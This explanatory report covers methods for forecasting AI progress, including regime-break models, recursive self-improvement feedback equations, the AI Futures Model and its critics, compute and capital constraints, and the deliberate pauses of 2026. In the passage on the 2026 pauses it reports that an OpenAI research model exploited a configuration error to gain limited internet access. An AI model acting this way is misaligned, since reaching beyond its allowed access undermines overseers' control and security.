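variance = 0.2 × 33² + 0.6 × 3² + 0.2 × 42² = 576

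The standard deviation is the square root of 576, or 24 points. In a normal distribution, 80% of the probability lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean, which gives a band from about 17 to 79. But that band omits both 15 and 90, which together have a 40% chance, so it has only a 60% chance of containing the outcome.

Actual progress would also vary within each regime. Adding random quarterly shocks of 2 points, as in the earlier fan chart example, spreads each outcome into a small bell curve, but the three curves barely overlap. The central 80% band runs from about 15 to 90. A gain between 60 and 75 has only about a 1% chance, whereas a normal curve with the same mean and spread would give it 18%. A fan chart drawn from the mixture's percentiles would have the correct width but hide this gap, so it helps to show the three paths separately.

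The mean is even less informative once the gains are converted to time horizons. Naam's rule of thumb is that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points, so the three gains would multiply it by 8, 512 and about 260,000. The mean multiplier is roughly 53,000, although there is an 80% chance that the actual multiplier will be 512 or less. The rule may well fail over such a large range, but the median would be a safer summary even if it holds.

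### Learning from past breaks

In 2006, Hashem Pesaran, Davide Pettenuzzo and Allan Timmermann published a method that estimates future breaks from earlier ones. Their model divides a series into regimes, each with its own behaviour. In every period there is some chance that the current regime will end. For a growth rate, the rule for the next regime could be

μ_new ~ N(m, s²)

Here m is the average growth rate across regimes and s measures how much the rates differ from one regime to another. The model is hierarchical because it estimates both the rate within each regime and the distribution that all the rates come from. If past breaks were small, it predicts small ones in future. To make a forecast, a computer simulates thousands of futures in which regimes end at random and new rates replace the old ones. The three economists tested the method on interest rates for US Treasury bills, and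 its forecasts were better than those of a range of alternatives.

Interest rates had decades of data with several breaks, but an AI series may have only two regimes. Suppose scores rose 7 points a year in one and 15 in the other, for an average of 11. With no other information, a standard calculation gives an 80% range for the next regime's rate of about −10 to 32 points a year. The negative part of that range is impossible for a record score, which can't fall. With eight past regimes that had the same average and spread, the range would be 2.5 to 19.5. Until AI has a longer history, the results of such a model will depend mostly on the forecaster's starting assumptions.

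### Where the probabilities come from

The frequency of breaks is just as uncertain. Suppose a forecaster counts the change that came with reasoning models as the only break in seven years of data, and starts by treating every yearly probability as equally likely. The estimated chance of a break is then 22% a year, with an 80% range from 7% to 41%. Over three years, the chance of another break is 20% at the low end of that range and 79% at the high end. Counting METR's finding at Anthropic as a second break would raise the yearly estimate to 33%.

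AI Impacts' rate of one jump per thousand years is much lower, but it includes only clear jumps worth at least a century of progress at the earlier pace. The group also found sharp changes of pace in 15 of 38 trends, which is closer to what a forecaster needs. That count can't be turned into a meaningful yearly rate, though, because some of the records cover decades and others millennia.

There is some theoretical reason to include a slow regime, although the plateaus Ge and colleagues estimated turned out to be too low. In their model, a product of three technologies grows at about two-thirds of its original rate once the first one matures, unless a new technology replaces it.

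That leaves expert judgement. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), even Christiano, the leading gradualist, gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. A forecaster can't use that figure directly as the weight for 30 index points a year, because a fast takeoff is a much more extreme event.

The weights of 20%, 60% and 20% in the example are invented, and small changes to them have a large effect on the forecast. Moving ten percentage points from the slow regime to the fast one raises the average three-year gain from 48 points to 55.5, and moving ten from fast to slow lowers it to 40.5. The evidence is too weak to say which of the three forecasts is best.

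## How is an acceleration caused by AI itself modelled?

Giving every year a fixed chance of a break treats the break as something that happens to AI progress from outside. But AI can also speed up its own development, by writing code and running experiments for the people who build the next model. A forecaster can include this as feedback, so that growth changes inside the model without anyone assuming a break. The effect can be large. In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson added feedback to a well-known forecast based on computing power. Its median date for AI that matches humans across the board moved from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

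### When feedback speeds up growth

Forecasters usually start from a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed for innovation in 1995. Research effort produces improvements, and each improvement can make the next one harder to find:

dA/dt = k · E^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, E is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below one, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The higher β is, the more quickly ideas become harder to find.

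Now suppose that better AI adds to research effort, so that E = A^φ. If AI does no research, φ is zero. If doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the research effort, φ is one. Putting this into the first equation and dividing by A gives

growth rate = k · A^(λφ − β)

Growth speeds up if λφ is larger than β, holds steady if they are equal, and fades if λφ is smaller. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take this long, in months:

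| λφ − β | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| −0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 | 48 |

In the top row, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. No real technology can do that, so the law has to fail at some point. In the bottom row, progress never stops, but five doublings take more than 11 years.

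The calculation holds human staff and computing power fixed. AI companies have been adding both, which can keep growth steady or increase it when growth from feedback alone would slow. A steepening trend alone therefore does not show that the feedback is self-sustaining.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write the condition in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They separate software efficiency, A, from AI capability, C, and write Ȧ for the speed at which software improves. Growth speeds up by itself if

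ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) · ε(C, A) > 1

The first term is the direct effect of existing software on further improvements. Economists have found it to be well below one in industries from farming to semiconductors. The product measures the feedback through AI itself, in which better software makes AI more capable and more capable AI finds improvements faster. Because these two effects are multiplied, a small value for either one reduces the whole product. Suppose the first term is 0.4, a 1% gain in software raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up improvements by 1%. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9, which is below one, so growth fades.

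These elasticities can also change. AI may take over the easy parts of research and leave people with the rest, or companies may run short of data or of compute for experiments. An acceleration could then sustain itself for a while and fade. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving AI software but not at most other work.

### From one worker's output to the pace of progress

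The link forecasters know least about is how much AI speeds up research. Companies mostly report gains in individual workers' output, which are larger than the resulting gains in the pace of progress.

Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's 2025 time horizon paper, worked through an example using Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding, then in the simplest economic model each researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

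Research also needs compute, and a faster researcher doesn't bring any. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

pace = (labour gain)^0.55 × (compute gain)^0.45

With no extra compute, a 2.8-fold gain in labour raises the pace of progress only 1.8-fold, and doubling the pace takes a 3.5-fold gain in labour. By the same formula, the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in METR's polls would nearly quadruple the pace, which is about twice the speed-up that METR found.

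Even the 2.8 may be too high, because AI tends to write longer code than people do, and researchers now produce programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. If the new code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, Kwa's estimate falls to about two. The 1.83 is an uncertain figure from an earlier METR experiment. He settles on 2.5, and notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusions.

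Greenblatt's formula has a bigger weakness for long forecasts, because it assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing compute to some extent. An alternative with the same weights makes the two much harder to substitute:

pace = 1 / (0.55/labour gain + 0.45/compute gain)

| Gain in labour, with no extra compute | Greenblatt's formula | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 1.8 times the pace | 1.5 times |
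| 1,000-fold | 45 times the pace | 2.2 times |

The two formulas give nearly the same result for gains of the size seen so far, so current data can hardly show which is right. But their results differ twentyfold for a company with a thousand times its present research labour. Much of the dispute about an intelligence explosion is over which formula to use.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

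In the September 2026 version of their paper, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the feedback loop, using the ECI to measure capability. They calculated that the loop would sustain an acceleration if each additional ECI point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. If the ECI rises by 14 points a year, productivity multiplies by 3.3 a year at 9% per point and by 7 at 15%.

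The loop was therefore adding to progress but wasn't strong enough to keep it accelerating. This is consistent with METR's November finding that AI had caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic, because AI can make a company much faster while further acceleration still depends on more staff and compute. Cunningham and colleagues also saw ample evidence that the 9% figure had been rising.

Their estimate depends heavily on those engineers' reports. In a July note for METR (2026) about an earlier version of the paper, two co-authors called its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

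Naam calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be only 1.7 times stronger. Naam made his estimate before METR's report, and he conceded that forecasters had often underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

Better data could narrow this gap. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, add that benchmarks mostly test software engineering and largely leave out how researchers come up with and choose between ideas. They recommend tracking how researchers spend their time.

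### Davidson's models of full automation

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts later, once AI has completely taken over AI research. Their simple model depends on the initial speed-up in software progress at that moment, how far software is from its physical limits, and r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Their medians were 8 for the initial speed-up and 1.2 for r.

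In the law above, r is 1/β if λ and φ both equal one. An r of 1.2 means each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, while an r of 0.8 means each takes 19% more. Davidson and Houlden thought it somewhat more likely than not that AI would make three years of progress in one year, and put the chance of more than ten years of progress in under a year at about 20%. They called the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and had little faith in its exact numbers.

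An r above one is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain itself. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI does all the research, whereas Cunningham and colleagues measure a period in which AI assisted human researchers. φ should rise as AI takes over more of the work, and feedback that fades today could then sustain itself.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a later model that adds a second loop through the rest of the economy, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, where growth heads to infinity. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, so the result depends largely on the speed of automation.

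### titotal's criticism of the AI 2027 model

The AI Futures Project's first timelines model, published with *AI 2027* in 2025, used a cruder form of acceleration. It forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", partly by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizon. In one version of this extrapolation, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

The blogger titotal objected that such a curve reaches infinity on nearly the same date almost regardless of the starting data. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time can never exceed 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The curve reaches a working month of 167 hours after 28 months if the horizon starts at 15 minutes, and after just under 45 months if it starts at 15 *nanoseconds*. A starting point 60 billion times lower therefore delays the forecast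 by 16 months, whereas it would delay an ordinary exponential with the same first doubling by more than 13 years. The date depends largely on the assumed 10% and hardly at all on the measured horizon. The blogger also saw little evidence or theory to support the curve.

Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland replied that titotal had found a few mistakes, which they would mostly fix, and offered a $500 reward. They rejected the main conclusion and maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They justified the curve by arguing that an AI able to do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so growth had to speed up at some point. That argument supports some acceleration eventually, but not 10% per doubling starting now.

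In December 2025 they replaced the model. Lifland had already distrusted the old one enough to put his own median for a superhuman coder at 2030, while the model gave December 2028. The following August he still thought 2030 was closer to the truth, but he made that judgment before METR's findings at Anthropic.

### Inside the AI Futures Model

The replacement, the AI Futures Model, simulates the feedback step by step. It begins with *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given level of ability, effective compute doubles without any new chips. In the model, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points.

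As effective compute rises, AI takes over more coding. The model adds up the work of human engineers and AI agents, using assumptions about how hard different coding tasks are. A few very hard tasks can delay full automation long after AI has learned the rest. The first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

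Faster coding lets a company run more experiments, up to the limits of its compute. How much it learns from them depends on research taste, the judgment about which experiments are worth running. Lifland's median assumption is that a top human researcher's taste is worth four times a median researcher's. In the model, AI's taste improves with its capability, which leads to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. Better research then makes software more efficient, with diminishing returns, which raises effective compute again.

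*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes August changes to its forecasting model. The model now simulates the training of the leading AI, because a better method has no effect until a company trains an AI with it. This makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

They also removed a form of double counting. The old version attributed today's pace to people alone, then added AI's help on top. The more AI already contributed, the more this exaggerated future progress.

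Nobody knows the right value for most of these parameters, so each author gives every parameter a probability distribution. A computer draws a value for each one, simulates the future, and repeats this many times to produce a forecast, which is the spread of arrival dates. The forecast depends strongly on who sets the distributions. In August, Kokotajlo's overall median for an AC was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. One difference is that Kokotajlo assumed AI's research taste improves faster as capability grows.

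The model assumes that training data improve in proportion to algorithms, which may make its dates too early. It omits AI's help in designing and making chips, which may make the later stages too slow. All the forecasts are conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible.

### Three anchors for the Automated Coder

The model depends on how much effective compute an AC requires. Nobody can measure that, so the model uses an estimate based on something that can be tracked today.

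The original anchor was METR's time horizon, which is easier to measure than the speed-up AI gives engineers and reflects coding ability more directly than revenue does. But the authors don't know which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does. They also disagree about how quickly the doubling time will shrink, the problem titotal had found in the earlier model. Naam adds that OpenAI's own 80% horizon on real research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

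The authors now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. If U is today's uplift, U_AC is the uplift at AC, and the excess doubles every D months, the wait is

D · log₂[(U_AC − 1) / (U − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. Reaching AC would then take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts it in May 2028. The full model allows the doubling time to shrink, so it can give earlier dates.

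This anchor's weakness is its measurement of today's uplift. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR believed was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, which is probably too high. Starting from 1.2 would move Kokotajlo's date to May 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to September 2027.

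The revenue anchor extends the link between capability and the leading AI company's revenue. The AI Futures Project found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. It then guesses how much a company would earn when it reached AC. If revenue grows sixfold a year (the project's range is five to seven), a threefold error in that guess moves the forecast date of AC by about seven months. Revenue also depends on things other than capability, such as how much compute a company uses to serve customers and its profit margin on that service.

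The three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate studies would be, because the same people chose the parameters for all three anchors. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, with one exception, but admit they may have leaned towards their existing views.

### Filtering the simulated futures

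METR's report then made it possible to test the model against a direct estimate of feedback. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's findings that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. By Greenblatt's formula, that corresponds to a 2.6-fold gain in research labour. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

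The model and its parameter distributions were kept, but every simulated path that did not match the estimate was discarded. Out of 10,000 paths drawn with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 would have reached 1.7. Among the remaining paths, the median date for an SAR was February 2027. In a typical one, AI's research taste had reached that of a median human researcher by September 2026, and further automation sped up progress after that.

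The authors compared this with several simpler methods, which they also published in November:

| Method | Assumption that drives the answer | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | AI already speeds up progress 1.7-fold, and automation adds more | February 2027 |
| Research taste | Progress continues at its recent, faster rate, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
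| Research gain per ECI point | The gain from each point keeps growing along a straight line | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | AI takes over research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Software feedback sustains itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Staff's reported gains keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Adding a second condition, that AI had sped up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026, made the filtered forecast later. Although a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, most paths that reached 1.7 by November had started below 1.2 in May and risen even faster.

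Suppose the speed-up rises over six months from 1.05 to 1.7 on one path and from 1.2 to 1.7 on another. Its excess over 1 grows 14-fold on the first path and 3.5-fold on the second. If the excess grows by the same factor over the next six months, the speed-up reaches almost 11 on the first path and about 3.5 on the second. The May condition removes paths like the first, so the forecast from the remaining paths is slower.

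Filtering can't repair a faulty model. If Anthropic sped up for a reason the model leaves out, the filter will attribute the speed-up to something the model includes, such as research taste, and then project that forward. Lifland and colleagues looked into why what happened was so unlikely under their model, but reached no strong conclusion.

The figure of 1.7 is also uncertain, because METR's estimate of the total speed-up has a wide range. The unfiltered model assigned high values a very low probability, so a calculation that allowed for error in METR's estimate would give more weight to paths below 1.7 and produce a later date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, partly because small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date a lot.

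## How are slowdowns and other downside risks represented?

The AI Futures Project's dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) assume that companies keep developing AI as fast as the technology allows. But chips could run short, investors could pull out, or companies and governments could decide to slow down. A forecaster can allow for such slowdowns in four ways. The examples below start from an index that gains 15 points a year, or 45 in three years. The other figures are invented.

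| Form | Example for the three-year gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed band | 45 points is most likely, with a 10% chance of less than 24 | Leaves out what would cause a shortfall |
| Lower-quantile forecast | The 10% floor is 24 points when chips are plentiful and 10 when they are scarce | Needs a long record that includes slow periods |
| Yearly chance of a shock | Each year brings a 10% chance that the pace drops to 5 points a year for good | The 10% is mostly a guess |
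| Forecast conditional on a constraint | If growth in computing power halves, the gain is about 22 points | Leaves out how likely the constraint is |

The skewed band uses the two-piece normal distribution from the fan chart, with spreads of 15 points below the peak and 9 above it. It gives about a 3% chance of a gain of 15 points or less. The yearly shock gives a 10% chance of a gain of exactly 15 points, because a shock at the start of the first year lowers the gain in all three years. A skewed band is therefore better for representing a general worry about many small setbacks, and a yearly probability for a sudden event such as a market crash.

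### Growth at risk

Economists use lower-quantile forecasts to estimate how bad a recession might be. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2016), in *Vulnerable Growth*, forecast the whole range of future US economic growth from current growth and a 105-measure index of financial conditions. The method became known as "growth at risk".

It relies on quantile regression. An ordinary regression draws a line through the middle of the data, whereas a quantile regression can draw one near the bottom, with only 5% of outcomes below it. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

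Σ w_t · |y_{t+h} − x_t β|

Here y_{t+h} is average growth over the next h quarters, x_t describes conditions today, and τ is the chosen quantile. The weight w_t is τ for outcomes above the line and 1 − τ for outcomes below it. For the 5th percentile, τ is 0.05, so an outcome below the line counts 19 times as much as one equally far above it. Suppose 95 outcomes lie above the line and five below. Raising the line slightly reduces the total weighted distance to the outcomes above in proportion to 95 × 0.05 and increases the total for those below in proportion to 5 × 0.95. These are equal, so the line stays where it is.

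When financial conditions tightened, the median forecast fell and the spread widened. Together these changes sharply lowered the 5th percentile, but they roughly cancelled out at the 95th, which barely moved. Current growth helped predict the median but not the extremes. The results held up when the three economists forecast each period using only earlier data, although they noted that tight financial conditions might signal trouble without causing it.

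For AI, the method would need an indicator that warns of slow periods, such as chip delivery times, memory prices or the cost of borrowing for data centres, recorded consistently through fast and slow periods alike. One indicator might not be enough for long, since *Machine-learning Growth at Risk* (Adrian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the variables behind downside risk in the US economy changed in importance over time.

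AI data also lack slow periods. *Vulnerable Growth* uses more than 40 years of quarterly data, and only eight or nine of those quarters fall below the 5% line. Time-horizon data go back only to 2019, so one or two quarters would fall below the line, and those would be the slowest quarters of a boom. Adding more benchmarks would not help much, because a chip shortage would affect them all at once. A forecaster could instead study chip sales or technology investment, which have been through several slumps, and then estimate how a slump would affect AI capability.

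### Power, chips, data and capital

Without a record of slumps, forecasters can ask whether the inputs to AI are likely to run out. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, examines each one:

| Input | Trend when Epoch AI wrote | What the trend requires by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Up 4 to 5 times a year | About 1,000 times as much for the largest models |
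| Capital | AI companies' revenue tripling each year | About $200 billion for a leading training cluster |
| Power | Demand from frontier AI up 2.1 times a year | Gigawatts for the largest models, near the average demand of a large city |
| Chips | Total installed capacity up 2.3 times a year | A growing share of all AI chips for each training run |
| Data | Training datasets up 2.7 times a year | More images, video and AI-generated data as human text runs short |

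Epoch AI concluded that all these trends could continue to 2030. It thought the most likely causes of a slowdown were a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

Even if the trend in training compute lasts until 2030, a shortage of chips could force it to slow soon afterwards. A leading training run used about 2.5% of installed capacity in 2025. If compute per run grows 4.5-fold a year and capacity grows 2.3-fold, that share almost doubles each year, reaching 37% after four years and 100% after about five and a half, in early 2031. Longer training runs would ease the problem, but companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, and several companies compete for the same supply.

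Capital can disappear faster than the other inputs. Investors can change their minds in a week, whereas a power shortage develops over years and planners can see it coming in the queue of unfinished projects. The risk of losing capital is therefore better represented as a yearly probability. Epoch AI's conclusion that the money could be found doesn't provide that probability.

### If compute growth slows

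Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute. Better algorithms raise it too, but finding them takes experiments, which also need compute. If companies divide their compute between training and experiments in steady proportions, the result is simple:

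growth of horizon = c × growth of compute

The constant c comes from past data. If compute growth slowed from two doublings a year to one, a horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every 14 months.

A partial check compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family used the same algorithms, so differences in ability came mostly from compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, as the forecasting model requires, though it levelled off a little for the largest models.

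In OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, the formula predicts a horizon of one working month at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown. If the levelling off in the largest models is real, the delays would be longer still, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

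Progress since then has made the 2033 date far too late. Even if the horizon doubled only every 14 months from GPT-6 Astra's level in November 2026, it would reach a working month in spring 2029.

The model also rules out a self-sustaining acceleration by assuming that only compute limits the discovery of better algorithms. To test this assumption, Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, and halving compute growth then cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assumed that research staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year, and AI could add research labour much faster. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later edition of its original time horizon paper, METR thought that limits on compute would slow progress somewhat, but that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of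 hours, as they now have.

### A one-off gain from reinforcement learning

Progress could also slow without any shortage, because companies can't keep expanding reinforcement learning faster than their total compute. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and its share grows tenfold a year, it uses all of it after two years. In the OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) expected compute for training reasoning models to reach this limit by 2026.

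On this view, the recent speed-up is temporary. AI models keep the ability they gained, but the old growth rate returns. If the horizon starts at 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every seven months, as it did before the speed-up, it would reach about 130 hours after one year and 430 after two. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach about 400 hours after one year and 4,000 after two.

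METR's November figures showed no sign of this slowdown, with a doubling time still at 3.6 months. The prediction may be wrong only about timing. AI's growing help with research could have offset shrinking gains from reinforcement learning, and nobody outside the companies has the data to separate the two effects. It's reasonable to assign some probability to a return to the older pace, but less than in early 2026.

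### The pauses of 2026

Forecasts rarely included deliberate slowdowns until 2026, when companies began to slow down on purpose. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research across the industry. They wrote that competition pressured each company not to slow down alone.

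OpenAI did so anyway the next month. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October with internet access blocked. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

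Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay on 30 November. The company had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Smaller-scale research continued, and Anthropic may extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

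Outsiders can't verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic knew the original start date or will see when training begins. Anthropic also released new models in November, so a chart of public models shows no gap yet.

These pauses are too short to matter much to a forecast. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a complete six-week halt would leave it about 23% lower than it would otherwise have been, and an 11-day halt 7% lower. METR's measurement errors are much larger than either reduction.

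The actual effect is probably smaller because research continues during a pause in training, and the company can apply the results once training restarts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Model to estimate that Anthropic's delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. Amodei was talking about Anthropic's lead over its rivals, so losing six weeks could hurt the company but hardly change when such capabilities arrive.

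A rule that applies to every new model could do more. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for all leading companies. A waiting period lengthens every round of the feedback loop, so it lowers the rate of progress and doesn't just shift the path once. Lifland estimated the median delays if companies kept to the rule throughout the acceleration:

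| Waiting period | Delay to an SAR | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer period generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

By early December the longer waiting period was still only a proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei supported slowing down but called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". The same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company also complained that its September pause had carried a "real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether rivals met similar standards.

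A forecast also depends on who slows down. A pause by the leading company alone would hold back the top score only until a rival caught up. A slowdown across the United States would hold it back for longer, and might slow China too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods.

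### Adding a pause to a conditional date

In their November update, Lifland and colleagues forecast that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The assumption makes sense for this kind of forecast because forecasters can't infer from test scores what governments will do, and someone deciding whether to support a pause needs to know what would happen without one. Lifland and colleagues also urge companies to pause, so they hope this assumption turns out to be wrong.

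Anyone who needs an overall probability has to add the chance of a slowdown, q:

P(by date T) = (1 − q) · P(by T, if no slowdown) + q · P(by T, if slowdown)

Suppose q is 25%. The other probabilities here are also invented:

| SAR arrives by the end of | No slowdown | Substantial slowdown | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60% | 10% | 47.5% |
| 2028 | 80% | 30% | 67.5% |
| 2029 | 88% | 50% | 78.5% |

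Combining the probabilities moves the median from late 2027 to about February 2028. Taking a weighted average of the two median dates would wrongly give May.

A slowdown is more likely if AI is advancing fast, because fast progress alarms people. The formula can account for this. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is 35% in the futures where an SAR would otherwise arrive by the end of 2027, and 10% in the rest. The overall chance is still 25%, but most of the slowdowns now happen in futures where they could delay an SAR past 2027, so the combined probability for 2027 drops from 47.5% to about 42%. In the formula, the probability of an early SAR without a slowdown is lower, because the futures without one now include more in which AI was advancing slowly anyway.

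Forecasters should also define in advance what counts as a "substantial" slowdown. Otherwise they could blame a missed date on a minor delay. For example, the six-week delay that Lifland estimates for Anthropic would explain little of a one-year miss.

### When faster progress is the danger

*Pacing the Frontier* warns that AI capability could grow faster than people's ability to understand and control it. On this view, the dangerous tail of the forecast is rapid progress, and the worst forecasting mistake is underestimating progress.

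The right amount of preparation depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a government prepares for AI to improve at a certain speed. Each point by which it underestimates the speed costs 4 units, and each point by which it overestimates costs 1. Preparing for a slightly higher speed saves 4 if the true speed turns out to be higher and wastes 1 if it doesn't. If F is the probability that the true speed is at or below the planned one, more preparation is worthwhile until

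4 × (1 − F) = 1 × F

This gives F = 0.8, so the government should plan for the 80th percentile of speed. Quantile regression finds the 80th percentile using the same weights, 0.8 for underestimates and 0.2 for overestimates.

If the forecast is a normal distribution centred on 15 points a year with a standard deviation of 6, the 80th percentile is about 20 points. Planning for 20 has an expected loss of 8.4 units, compared with 12 for planning for 15. The 80th percentile of speed corresponds to the 20th percentile of arrival time. In the combined SAR forecast above, the 20th percentile falls around June 2027, about eight months before the median, if the probability is spread evenly over the year.

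The four-to-one ratio is invented, and a real government would have to debate which ratio to use. A nine-to-one ratio would mean planning for the 90th percentile. The calculation also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the error, but being unprepared for a catastrophe could do far more harm than that. Overreacting does harm too, such as when rules delay useful medical research for years.

A data centre developer may face the opposite ratio. If unused chips cost it four times as much as turning customers away, it should plan for the 20th percentile of demand. The developer and the government can therefore sensibly prepare for very different rates of AI progress, even if they use the same forecast.

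## What do scenarios add, and should they carry probabilities?

A government that plans for the 80th percentile of AI progress knows how fast capability might grow, but not who will have access to the best models, how far employers will trust them or whether countries will cooperate. A scenario describes these conditions together, so planners can see how a policy would work under them.

### How scenarios are made

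The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains the method in detail. In 2023 the office and more than 70 experts picked five "critical uncertainties", highly uncertain questions that mattered greatly for the future of AI. They covered how capable AI would be, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it and how far countries would cooperate. For each, the office defined two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030.

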